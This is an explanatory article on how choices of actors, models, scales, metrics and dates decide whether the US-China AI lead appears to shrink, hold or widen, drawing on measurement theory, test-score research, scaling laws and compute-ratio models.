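# How the choice of measure decides whether an AI lead looks constant, shrinking or widening

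## What it means to say that an AI lead is growing or shrinking

An AI lead is the distance between the most capable AI models of one country or company and those of another. Governments most often discuss the United States' lead over China, and estimates of it differ widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field published in April, stated that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead. On May 1, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the best Chinese model it had tested about eight months behind.

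The main American developers of these models are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the Chinese ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differed just as widely later in the year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a state media report from October, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, and named export controls among the pressures on them.

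Those controls are the main reason the trend matters to policy. US-led restrictions keep some of the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China, but *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) reported that China has been catching up rapidly. A shrinking gap can be used to argue either that the controls have failed or that they should be tightened, and both arguments require knowing which direction the gap is moving. Anthropic argued for tightening them in July 2026. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that the company said Chinese rivals were closing in through unauthorized distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another without permission.

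### Five choices behind a claim about the gap

The statement "the gap is shrinking" is incomplete until the writer has chosen which actors to compare, which of their models to use, what scale to measure them on, how to express the distance between them, and which dates to measure it between.

AI leads are usually measured between countries, but they can also be measured between companies. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other on Arena, a leaderboard that rates models by human votes. Stanford HAI had found a spread of about 97 points among the top four in the previous year's edition of its report. The gap between the top companies had shrunk, regardless of any change in the gap between the two countries.

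An actor's frontier, meaning its most capable models at a given date, depends on which models are counted. CAISI compared publicly released models, so a system that a company was still using only internally did not affect its eight-month figure. Models can also be divided into closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service, and open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. On Arena, the lead of the best closed model over the best open-weight one grew from 7 points in August 2024 to 49 points in March 2026. The best open-weight model at that time, GLM-5, was Chinese, but the best Chinese model overall was Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, which trailed by 39 points. An analyst who used GLM-5 to represent China would have reported an American lead of 49 points instead of 39.

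A comparison can also be limited to models of a similar size. In late 2024 the Chinese evaluation organization SuperCLUE found that Chinese models averaged 7.14 points more than foreign ones in the small-model class, while foreign models kept the lead in hard reasoning. The Jamestown Foundation's analysis of those results is titled *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured*.

A scale consists of a set of tests and a unit for reporting the results, and changing either can change the measured lead. The choice of tests alone can make a large difference. DeepSeek's own published results show its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old, whereas CAISI used different tests and found a lag of eight months.

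One can measure an AI lead by subtracting the scores, dividing them, or finding how much time separates them. The research organization Epoch AI has measured one gap in two of these ways. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its combined capability index, or by four months.

The choice of dates is the easiest to overlook, but it can change whether a lead appears to be growing or shrinking. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) starts its comparison in May 2023, when the top American model had more than 1,300 Arena points and the top Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. The gap then fell steeply, to 39 points by March 2026. But DeepSeek-R1 had come within 5 points of the leading American model in February 2025, and a comparison that starts then shows the American lead growing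 almost eightfold in the same data. The gap was unusually small that month, and it moved up and down over the following year. Starting in May 2023 has a similar weakness, because most of the narrowing was over by early 2025.

### Score gap and time lag

Two of the ways to measure a lead, the score gap and the time lag, are easiest to tell apart on a chart. If the horizontal axis shows the date and the vertical axis shows the score, the leader and the follower each have a rising curve, with the leader's above. The score gap is the vertical distance between the curves on a given date. The time lag is the horizontal distance between them at the follower's current score, which is the number of months since the leader reached that score.

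When the leader improves at a steady pace, a simple formula connects the two:

score gap = leader's pace × time lag

Epoch AI's 8 points and four months fit a pace of roughly two points a month. The formula also shows that the score gap can change while the time lag stays the same. Suppose a leader gains two points a month and a follower takes the same path six months later. The score gap is 12 points. If the leader speeds up to four points a month and the follower does the same six months later, the score gap rises to 24 points, but the lag is still six months. If the score is a percentage and both sides approach 100, the curves flatten and the score gap shrinks toward zero, while the follower remains six months behind.

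The gap in scores can widen and then narrow even if the lag in months stays the same. In practice, the lag also varies. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models have trailed American capabilities by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

### One pair of models, three trends

Percentages on a single test can give conflicting trends, even for the same actors, models and dates. Suppose a leader answers 60% of the questions correctly and its follower answers 40%. Later, the leader scores 90% and the follower 80%.

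Subtraction gives a gap of 20 points at first and 10 points later.

Measured by the ratio of odds, the lead instead stays constant. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. At 60% the leader's odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and at 40% the follower's are 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, so the leader's odds are 2.25 times the follower's. At the later date the leader's odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the follower's are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the ratio is again 2.25.

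The third calculation compares error rates. At first the follower gets 60% of the questions wrong and the leader 40%, so the follower errs 1.5 times as often. Later the error rates are 20% and 10%, so the follower errs twice as often.

| How to express the distance | 60% and 40% | 90% and 80% | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in scores | 20 points | 10 points | Shrinking |
| Ratio of odds | 2.25 | 2.25 | Constant |
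| Ratio of error rates | 1.5 | 2 | Widening |

These calculations are all correct, and each has a use. The difference is the number of extra questions, out of every hundred, that the leader gets right. The ratio of error rates tells a buyer how many times more often the cheaper model will need correcting, though the same buyer might care more about the number of extra corrections, which fell from 20 per hundred to 10. The ratio of odds is less intuitive, but it treats successes and failures alike, since swapping them only inverts the ratio. It is also the natural measure of distance in several statistical models that combine results from many tests.

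The time lag can't be calculated from these four numbers. The leader must have passed 80% at some point between the two dates, so the lag at the second date is shorter than the interval between them. But the numbers don't show how long before the first date the leader stood at 40%.

### Scales that carry only an order

The conflict in the table arises because people assume, whenever they subtract one score from another, that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the classic account of when that assumption holds in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which sorts scales by how freely one can change the numbers without losing what they express.

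An ordinal scale gives only the order of the things it measures. His example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral but the size of the step between two numbers has no meaning. Applying the same strictly increasing function to every value, which is called rescaling below, preserves the order, so the scale works as well as before.

On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is of this kind, and so are calendar dates. The permitted changes are narrower: multiply by a positive constant and add another, x′ = ax + b. A ratio scale has a true zero as well, as length, weight and duration do, and then only multiplication by a constant is allowable, as in the conversion from feet to inches. (Stevens had a fourth type, the nominal scale, for numbers that serve merely as names,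 like those of football players.)

A statement about measurements is meaningful only if it remains true after every change that the scale permits, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" fails this test, because 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. "The temperature rose twice as much today as yesterday" passes, because rises of 10 and 5 degrees Celsius are rises of 18 and 9 degrees Fahrenheit. By the same test, a lead expressed as a percentage of a score needs a ratio scale.

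Saying that AI model A is ahead of model B requires only a scale that ranks them, because a higher score stays higher under every strictly increasing function. Saying that the gap is growing means comparing two differences, the leader's score minus the follower's now and the same subtraction at an earlier date. Rescaling an interval scale doesn't change which difference is larger, because the added constant cancels out and the multiplier scales both differences by the same factor. An ordinal scale can be rescaled by any strictly increasing function, and some of these do change which difference is larger.

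Cubing the scores from the worked example keeps the four results in the same order but turns the shrinking gap into a growing one. The cubed scores have a practical meaning. If a job requires three correct answers in a row, and errors are independent, the chance of finishing it is the cube of the chance of one correct answer. The leader's 60% becomes 21.6% and the follower's 40% becomes 6.4%, a gap of about 15 points. Later, 90% and 80% become 72.9% and 51.2%, a gap of about 22 points. Stevens proposed a similar test: if a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes its values, it is not even an interval scale.

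Whenever both sides have improved and the leader was ahead at both times, some rescaling makes the gap grow and another makes it shrink. Stretching a part of the scale that lies only inside the later gap makes the gap grow, and stretching a part that lies only inside the earlier gap makes it shrink. A few statements about trends hold on every scale. If the follower stood still while the leader advanced, the gap grew on any scale. The same is true of statements that the follower has overtaken the leader or that the two are exactly equal. Whether they are "nearly equal" does depend on the scale, because it is a matter of distance.

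Measuring a lead as a time lag largely avoids this problem. Durations lie on a ratio scale, so it makes sense to say that a lag has doubled, and the length of the lag depends only on when each side reached the same level. Cubing all the scores bends both curves but doesn't change the dates on which they reach that level. However, the lag does depend on the scale if an analyst fits a straight trend line through scattered models, since a line that is straight on one scale curves on another. The lag can also change with a new set of tests, because different tests can change the order of the models as well as rescale their scores, which is why the lag is two months on DeepSeek's tests and eight on CAISI's.

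Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply these distinctions. Velleman and Wilkinson argued in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that users of Stevens's categories ignore both early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal scores, though improper, often leads to fruitful results, and he saw no good purpose in outlawing it. But a trend in a gap is more easily distorted than an average. The educational psychologist Robert Thorndike wrote in 1966 that unequal units do little harm in rough studies of how two variables relate, but are much more serious in studies of how scores change.

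### The same problem in school test scores

Economists faced this problem long before chatbots were ranked. Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt found that the reading gap between black and white children in the United States was modest at the start of kindergarten and widened sharply over the first school years. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) examined how much of that widening came from how the tests assigned points.

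They begin with an invented case in which a test covers three skills, each building on the one before. Of two black children, one has none of the skills and the other has two. Of two white children, one has one skill and the other has two. A year later, every child has learned one more. The gap in the number of skills has not changed, but the groups at first differed only by the first skill and now differ only by the second. If the first skill is reading and writing English and the second is reading and writing Latin, one may well decide that the first is worth far more and that the gap has therefore nearly vanished. Someone who values the second skill more will conclude from the same achievements that the gap has grown.

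Bond and Lang then turned to real scores from two national surveys, drawn from the Peabody Individual Achievement Test (PIAT) and the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study (ECLS-K). They defined the gap as the average white score minus the average black score, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely all the scores in a grade spread. They used a computer program to search a flexible family of formulas for the rescaling that made the gap grow most between kindergarten and third grade, and for the one that made it grow least. The program rejected every formula that would have changed the order of the scores.

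| Test and scale | Gap at kindergarten | Gap in third grade |
|---|---|---|
| PIAT, original scale | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| PIAT, least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| PIAT, most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| ECLS-K, original scale | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| ECLS-K, least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| ECLS-K, most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 |

Depending on the measure, the same children's answers on the PIAT can show a gap that more than doubles or one that nearly disappears. On the ECLS-K, the gap grows under every measure, by between 0.05 and 0.64 standard deviations.

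These scales are strange, and an obvious objection is that a program told to look for extremes will find such scales. They resemble staircases, with long stretches where extra correct answers count for almost nothing and a few places where they count for a great deal. Bond and Lang replied that such a scale may suit small children, if they differ mainly in a handful of abilities such as recognizing letters or words. They also admitted that the resulting range was too wide to be much help, and looked for a reason to prefer one scale over the others.

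For prediction, they chose the rescaling under which results on an earlier test correlate best with results on a later one. Under this rule, the gap fell from 0.24 to 0.19 in the PIAT and grew from 0.47 to 0.73 in the ECLS-K, with all of the growth coming after the end of first grade. A sensible rule for choosing the scale thus removed the widening from one survey but left much of it in the other.

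A better statistical model does not by itself solve the problem, though some specialists in testing believe it does. Item response models estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, one extra unit of ability always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, which looks like the equal step that an interval scale requires. Bond and Lang cite a 1975 argument against this reading by Frederic Lord, one of the founders of the method. If we replace ability with any strictly increasing function of it and adjust the formula to match, the model fits the answers exactly as well. The data therefore cannot show that equal steps in odds are equal steps in ability. For the two AI models in the earlier example, the constant 2.25 is a fact about odds, and calling the lead itself constant requires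 a further decision to treat odds as the right unit.

The remaining option is to tie the scores to something outside the test. In a follow-up study, Bond and Lang rescaled each score by the amount of schooling that children with that score eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the gap was roughly constant from grade to grade. Such an anchor gives the units a meaning, but someone still has to choose it. Scores could be tied to wages, for example, or to the logarithm of wages, on which equal steps are equal percentage raises. Bond and Lang regard that choice as essentially a judgment about welfare. Anyone who anchors an AI score to revenue or to hours of human work faces a similar choice.

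## Training loss and a fixed ratio of computing power

Training loss measures how badly a language model predicts text. It is further from practical use than a benchmark score, but a simple formula links it to computing power. We can use that formula to calculate how a lead changes when one developer always trains with ten times as much computation as another.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 1% gives 4.6, and 100% gives zero. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text. When they use text kept out of training, as they usually do, they call the average validation loss. A model with an average loss of 1.8 typically gives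 the right token a probability of e^(−1.8), or about 17%.

If the leader's loss is 0.06 lower than the follower's, the leader typically gives the right token a probability about 6% higher, because e^0.06 is about 1.06.

### The part of the loss that training cannot remove

Training cannot bring the loss to zero, because most sentences could continue in several ways. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give the example of the first token in a passage, where a model has no earlier text to use and can at best learn how common each token is. The lowest loss that any model could reach is called the irreducible loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates it with the entropy of the text, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. The rest of the loss, called the reducible loss, is the model's own error, and more training can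 still lower it.

Reducible loss falls roughly as a power of the computation that goes into training:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, E is the irreducible loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. Researchers estimate E, A and α by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to their losses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that such a law is a local empirical model and not a universal theorem.

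The exponent α comes from a formula with two separate terms, one for the number of parameters N (the values a model learns in training) and one for the number of training tokens D:

L = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a larger model only by using less text. Pearce and Song show that under the best split between the two, both terms shrink in proportion to C to the power −pq/(p + q). The "Chinchilla" study by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) estimated p at 0.339 and q at 0.285, which makes α about 0.155.

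Because the exponent is only 0.155, ten times the computation removes just 30% of the reducible loss. Halving that loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or nearly 90, times the computation.

Some researchers leave out the floor and fit a power law to the whole loss. Kaplan and colleagues did so in 2020 and found an exponent of 0.057. Pearce and Song traced most of the difference between this and the Chinchilla figure to the missing floor, the use of small models and a parameter count that left some parameters out. Without a floor, a developer with ten times its rival's computation would always have a total loss 12% lower, whereas with a floor that percentage would shrink as both developers used more computation.

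### A constant tenfold lead

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the Chinchilla estimates in this form:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Suppose a follower trains a model with 10^24 operations and a leader trains one with 10^25. Later, both use a hundred times as much, 10^26 and 10^27. The compute ratio, the leader's training computation divided by the follower's, is 10 both times.

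For the follower's earlier model, C^(−0.155) is 10^(−24 × 0.155) = 10^(−3.72), or about 0.0001905. Multiplying by 1070 gives a reducible loss of 0.2039, and adding the floor gives a total of 1.904. The same steps give the other rows.

| Model | Operations | Reducible loss | Total loss | 1 / reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, earlier | 10^24 | 0.2039 | 1.904 | 4.90 |
| Leader, earlier | 10^25 | 0.1427 | 1.843 | 7.01 |
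| Follower, later | 10^26 | 0.0999 | 1.800 | 10.01 |
| Leader, later | 10^27 | 0.0699 | 1.770 | 14.31 |

The lead can now shrink, stay the same or grow, as it did with the benchmark percentages of 60, 40, 90 and 80 in the previous section.

| How to express the distance | Earlier | Later | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in loss | 0.061 | 0.030 | Shrinking |
| Ratio of reducible losses | 1.43 | 1.43 | Constant |
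| Difference in inverse reducible loss | 2.1 | 4.3 | Widening |

The inverse has some practical meaning, since a model that errs half as often can work about twice as long before its first mistake. All three rows use the same four models, and taking the logarithm or inverse of the reducible loss rescales it without changing the order of the models.

A ratio of 10 is close to some real differences in hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page gives an estimate from November 2026 that a large Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, a ratio of about 14. This figure can't serve as the compute ratio between the two countries' best models, because a site's capacity is different from the computation that goes into one model.

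### How far to trust the constants

The constant ratio of 1.43 depends on knowing the floor, but the difference in loss doesn't, because the floor cancels out in the subtraction. We can see how much this matters by keeping the four total losses from the example and supposing that an analyst has set the floor slightly too low or too high.

| Assumed floor | Earlier ratio of reducible losses | Later ratio | Trend |
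|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 1.32 | 1.25 | Shrinking |
| 1.70 | 1.43 | 1.43 | Constant |
| 1.75 | 1.66 | 2.51 | Widening |

An error of 0.05 is enough to reverse the trend, and published estimates of the floor differ by more than that. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs 240 of the Chinchilla study's training runs from one of its charts and refits the formula. It puts the floor at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, instead of the original 1.69. The original team's fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values.

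A floor of 1.82 is higher than the total loss of 1.770 that the example gives for the largest model, so the two sets of constants can't both be right about a model of that size. The three trends have the same directions with all of the refitted constants. For the same four amounts of computation, the difference in loss falls from 0.048 to 0.021, the ratio stays at 1.51, and the difference in inverse reducible loss grows from 3.6 to 8.1.

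The example also applies the formula far beyond the data it was fitted to. The Chinchilla study's training runs went up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Training a model at both limits would take about 5 × 10^22 operations, and the largest model in the example takes about 20,000 times as many.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined how quickly such forecasts diverge. They fitted the usual formula to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest computation in the data, estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits. Some of this difference came from the standard fitting method, which often misses the best fit. Better fitting would not remove all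 of it, because in an artificial data set the estimates from two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75. The uncertainty can therefore be larger than the tenfold lead. The example reliably shows how the three measures behave under the formula, but it is a poor guide to the losses of actual frontier models.

### The rule for a fixed ratio

The same reasoning works for any measure of performance that rises with computation. Call the measure M(C) and the compute ratio r. The gap is then

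M(r × C) − M(C)

If the leader always uses r times as much computation as the follower, the logarithm of its computation is always greater by log r. On a chart that plots performance against the logarithm of computation, the leader therefore stays a fixed distance to the right of the follower. The performance gap between them is the amount the curve rises over that distance.

If the curve is a straight line, so that M = k × log C plus a constant, the rise is always k × log r and the gap stays constant. If the measure grows more slowly than log C, the curve flattens and the gap closes. If the measure grows faster than log C, the curve steepens and the gap widens. (This assumes that the slope eventually settles into rising, falling or staying level. A slope that falls toward some value above zero narrows the gap without closing it.)

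The three ways of expressing loss fall on different sides of this line. To make higher numbers better, put a minus sign in front of the reducible loss. That measure rises toward zero and flattens, and algebra gives the gap as

(1 − r^(−α)) × A × C^(−α)

With a ratio of 10, the bracket is 0.30, so the leader's loss is always lower than the follower's by 30% of the follower's reducible loss. The gap shrinks because the follower's reducible loss keeps falling.

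The logarithm of the reducible loss is log A − α × log C, which is a straight line in log C. The gap between the two developers on this measure is always α × log r, so the ratio of the follower's reducible loss to the leader's stays at 10^0.155, or 1.43. The inverse of the reducible loss is C^α / A, which grows faster than log C, and the gap on this measure is always 43% of the follower's value. A hundredfold increase in both developers' computation divides the gap in loss by 100^0.155, about 2.04, and multiplies the gap in the inverse by the same number.

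Benchmark results can fall on the straight line too. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted an equation in which the log-odds of a correct answer are linear in log C, and found that ten times the computation added 0.79 to the log-odds. On that estimate, a constant tenfold lead in computation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.79, or about 2.2, at every level of performance.

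### A fixed budget against a growing one

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, all at MIT, made a different comparison, in which the compute ratio keeps growing. A "meek" developer spends $1,000 on training a model every year. A leading developer also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. They argued that powerful AI will spread widely if, even in this case, a large lead in money and chips produces only a small lead in performance.

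Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The meek developer's effective compute grows by a factor of about 3.9 (1.4 × 2.8) a year, and the leader's by a factor of 14.

With C₀ for the starting computation and t for the years since the start, the difference in loss is

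A × (3.9^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

Both terms shrink toward zero, but the leader's shrinks faster, so a gap opens at first. Later the leader has little reducible loss left to remove while the meek developer is still improving, so the gap closes. The table uses Gundlach and colleagues' constants and starts at 10^20 operations, the amount they assume $1,000 buys.

| Years since the start | Compute ratio | Difference in loss | Ratio of reducible losses |
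|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 | 52 |

The gap in loss peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years. The timing depends only on the growth rates and the exponent, not on the starting budget. Gundlach and colleagues place the start in 2017 for a budget of $1,000. For a budget the size of GPT-2's in 2019, which they put at $25,000 to $50,000, the peak falls in the early to mid-2020s. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.057, the gap takes nine or ten years to peak.

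By contrast, the ratio of reducible losses in the last column of the table never stops growing, and its logarithm rises in proportion to time. The paper's conclusion of convergence therefore applies to differences in loss, but the same model shows permanent divergence if the measure is how many times smaller the leader's reducible loss is.

Gundlach and colleagues gave several reasons to treat the difference in loss as important. One was that it determines how much text an ideal observer needs to tell which of two models predicts better. If the observer accepts a 5% chance of error, the expected number of tokens is 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. For the tenfold lead above, that is about 43 tokens at the earlier date and 88 at the later one. The models become harder to tell apart on ordinary text, although fewer tokens would be enough if the text came from a field in which one model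 was weak.

The paper also considers users who want to run a model without training one. The price of running a model of a given quality had fallen by a factor of at least nine a year, so a fixed budget pays for a model that is effectively nine times larger each year. Training a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computation, because a larger model is best trained on more text. On these assumptions, users with a fixed budget catch up much sooner than developers with a fixed budget.

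The observed data gave weaker support. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best MMLU-Pro score of any model with the best score among models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap had narrowed sharply. However, that result concerns the price of running a model. MMLU-Pro scores also have a ceiling, so the gap would probably narrow somewhat as scores rise, even if the underlying lead did not change.

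Training budgets are the paper's main subject, but Gundlach and colleagues had no figures on computation and used the number of parameters as a stand-in. Developers publish that number only for open models, and a small model may perform well because of extra training or training on a larger model's outputs. By this measure, the gap appeared constant or widening, and the researchers called the data inconclusive. For models with seven billion parameters, their theory predicted a peak around 2027, but the largest gap they observed came in 2023 and 2024. The paper is best read as an argument about what scaling laws imply, with little direct evidence that the predicted decline has begun.

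### "Meek" and "mighty" measures

In July 2026 the same three researchers and two colleagues revised the argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They found that the 2025 conclusion holds for only some measures of performance, and they identified which ones.

They consider any measure P that changes smoothly with effective compute and never falls as compute rises. One developer's effective compute grows by a factor of a every year and another's by a larger factor b, with both factors above 1. The measure is meek if, for every such pair of growth rates and every starting point C₀, the gap

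P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀)

approaches zero as time goes on. A measure that is not meek is mighty. On a mighty measure the leader keeps some advantage, but the gap need not grow and may settle at a constant size.

Every measure with an upper limit is meek. As effective compute grows without end, each developer's performance rises or stays level, but it can't pass the limit. Both developers therefore approach the same value, the lowest ceiling that performance never exceeds, and the difference between them approaches zero. Loss with a minus sign in front has such a ceiling, so the 2025 result is a special case. The argument also holds when the ceiling is below a perfect score.

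A measure without a ceiling can also be meek if it grows slowly enough. Fogelson and colleagues proved that such a measure is meek exactly when it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute. This holds provided the measure's slope, when plotted against log log C, eventually keeps rising or keeps falling.

This boundary, log log C, is much stricter than log C, the boundary for a fixed compute ratio, because the compute ratio in this comparison never stops growing. After t years, the logarithm of effective compute is t × log b + log C₀ for the leader and t × log a + log C₀ for the follower. The difference between these logarithms increases every year, so a measure linear in log C shows a widening gap. But their ratio approaches a constant, log b / log a, which is 1.93 with the growth rates from the 2025 paper. Taking logarithms again turns this constant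 ratio into a constant difference of about 0.66. The gap in a measure equal to log log C therefore approaches a constant, just as the gap in log C is constant when the compute ratio is fixed.

For measures between the two boundaries, whether the gap closes or widens depends on whether the ratio of computing power is fixed or growing. If the measure is the square root of log C, for example, the gap closes with a fixed ratio and widens forever with a growing one.

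| Measure | Fixed compute ratio | Fixed budget against a growing one |
|---|---|---|
| Any measure with a ceiling, such as loss with a minus sign | Closes | Closes |
| log log C | Closes | Constant |
| Square root of log C | Closes | Widens |
| log C, such as the logarithm of reducible loss with a minus sign | Constant | Widens |
| A positive power of C, such as inverse reducible loss | Widens | Widens |

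A fixed ratio may often describe the competition between American and Chinese developers more accurately than a growing one. Unlike a developer with $1,000 a year, a large Chinese company can increase its spending. If both sides' effective compute grows at the same rate, the gap in loss shrinks from the beginning, without the early rise in the 2025 model. If export controls or a shortage of money made one side's effective compute grow more slowly than the other's year after year, the ratio would grow.

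Fogelson and colleagues point out that a leader can keep increasing its spending exponentially only if its revenue keeps pace, which is not certain. They also proved that slower growth would leave the classification unchanged, as long as each developer's compute still rises as a power of time and the leader's exponent is higher. Convergence would then take longer. If the leader's compute stopped growing faster than the other developers', the ratio would become fixed and log C would again be the boundary.

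### How long convergence takes

A proof that a gap approaches zero doesn't show how quickly it shrinks. In the 2025 model, the difference in loss takes about 21 years to fall below 0.01. That threshold is arbitrary, but the rate of decline follows from the model. Once the leader has almost no reducible loss left, the gap nearly equals the follower's reducible loss, which halves every 3.3 years.

The gap can also grow for years before it shrinks. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with success rates on software tasks, using trends published by METR, which evaluates AI models. A leader and a meek developer start level in March 2023, and the meek developer then advances at 55% of the leader's speed. With their constants, the gap in success on tasks that take a person four hours peaks at about 47 percentage points around the start of 2028 and doesn't fall below five points until 2034. They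 describe these curves as stylized estimates, not forecasts. Policymakers in the first five years would see the lead widen on a measure that the theorem classifies as meek.

Even a tiny gap can matter when only rank counts. If a contract goes to the highest-scoring model, the leader wins it however close the follower is. Fogelson and colleagues note that their framework does not cover such contests, because the reward also depends on the rival's performance.

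The speed of convergence depends heavily on the assumption that everyone benefits from better algorithms. If the leader instead kept all algorithmic progress to itself and the meek developer gained only from cheaper hardware, the difference in loss in the 2025 model would peak at 0.55 after 5.8 years, instead of at 0.20 after 3.3 years. It would halve every 13 years and take about 85 years to fall below 0.01. The theorem would still hold, because the meek developer's effective compute would still be growing, but it would matter little for decisions made today.

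The truth probably lies between these cases. Mertens and colleagues estimated that shared progress made computation 7.5 times as effective between the first part of their data (starting in late 2022) and the last (ending in March 2025). They also found that a typical small developer would need 2.3 times as much computation as DeepSeek, and about 60 times as much as Microsoft, to reach the same score. At the frontier these advantages mattered less, and computation accounted for 80% to 90% of performance.

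A private advantage of constant size doesn't prevent convergence, because it works like a larger compute ratio. A developer with ten times the computation and algorithms twice as efficient has an effective ratio of 20. Only an advantage that keeps growing slows the follower's catching up. Mertens and colleagues estimated a single average advantage for each developer over the whole period, so their results can't show whether the leaders' private advantages are growing.

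Some algorithmic improvements also help large training runs more than small ones, so they benefit the leader most even if everyone learns of them. Fogelson and colleagues treat this as an increase in the leader's growth rate, which leaves the eventual result unchanged but can widen the gap in the meantime.

### Skills that an average over human text can miss

A small difference in average loss can hide a large difference in ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that has learned arithmetic gives these tokens a probability near 100%, and a model that has not gives them 1%. If the two are otherwise identical, their average losses differ by only 4.6/10,000, or about 0.0005. Gundlach and colleagues raise the same concern about arithmetic and add that an adversary may seek out the situations where its opponent is weak.

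They were also unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries to solve problems and training rewards successful attempts. Developers now use it widely after pretraining, the initial training on text. Loss on human text measures how well a system imitates what people have written, but reinforcement learning can teach it to do things that few or no people have written down.

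In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well pretraining loss still predicts performance after this stage. They trained small models on records of human chess games, showed them examples of reasoning about chess positions, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Across four model sizes, models with a lower loss on human games solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 with the least reinforcement learning and 0.99 with the most. One language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern across 14 versions saved during pretraining on mathematical text.

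Loss is therefore still a useful predictor, at least in small models, but it does not predict the size of a lead on its own. Shen and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the share of puzzles solved by about the same amount, until the puzzles became too easy. This gain was larger for models pretrained on more text. So as two models receive equal and growing amounts of reinforcement learning, the one with more pretraining pulls further ahead for a while, even though their pretraining losses no longer change.

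On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had previously given a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. If two developers start from equally good pretrained models and one then spends ten times as much on reinforcement learning, the resulting lead does not appear in their pretraining loss.

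## Benchmark percentages

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Evaluators run benchmarks on finished models, so the scores include the effects of reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

Multiple-choice questions are simple to mark. For a programming task, the evaluator typically gives the model some existing code and a computer to work on, then runs automatic tests on the result. Some benchmarks give partial credit, so their score is the average credit per task. An easy question usually counts as much as a hard one. A rise from 40% to 41% and a rise from 95% to 96% both mean one more correct answer per hundred, even if the second takes a far better model.

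### Why scores follow an S-curve

A weak model fails nearly every question on a hard test, and extra training computation raises its score little at first. The score climbs quickly once the model starts to answer the many questions of medium difficulty. Near the top, only the hardest questions are left, and progress slows again. The score therefore follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of computation.

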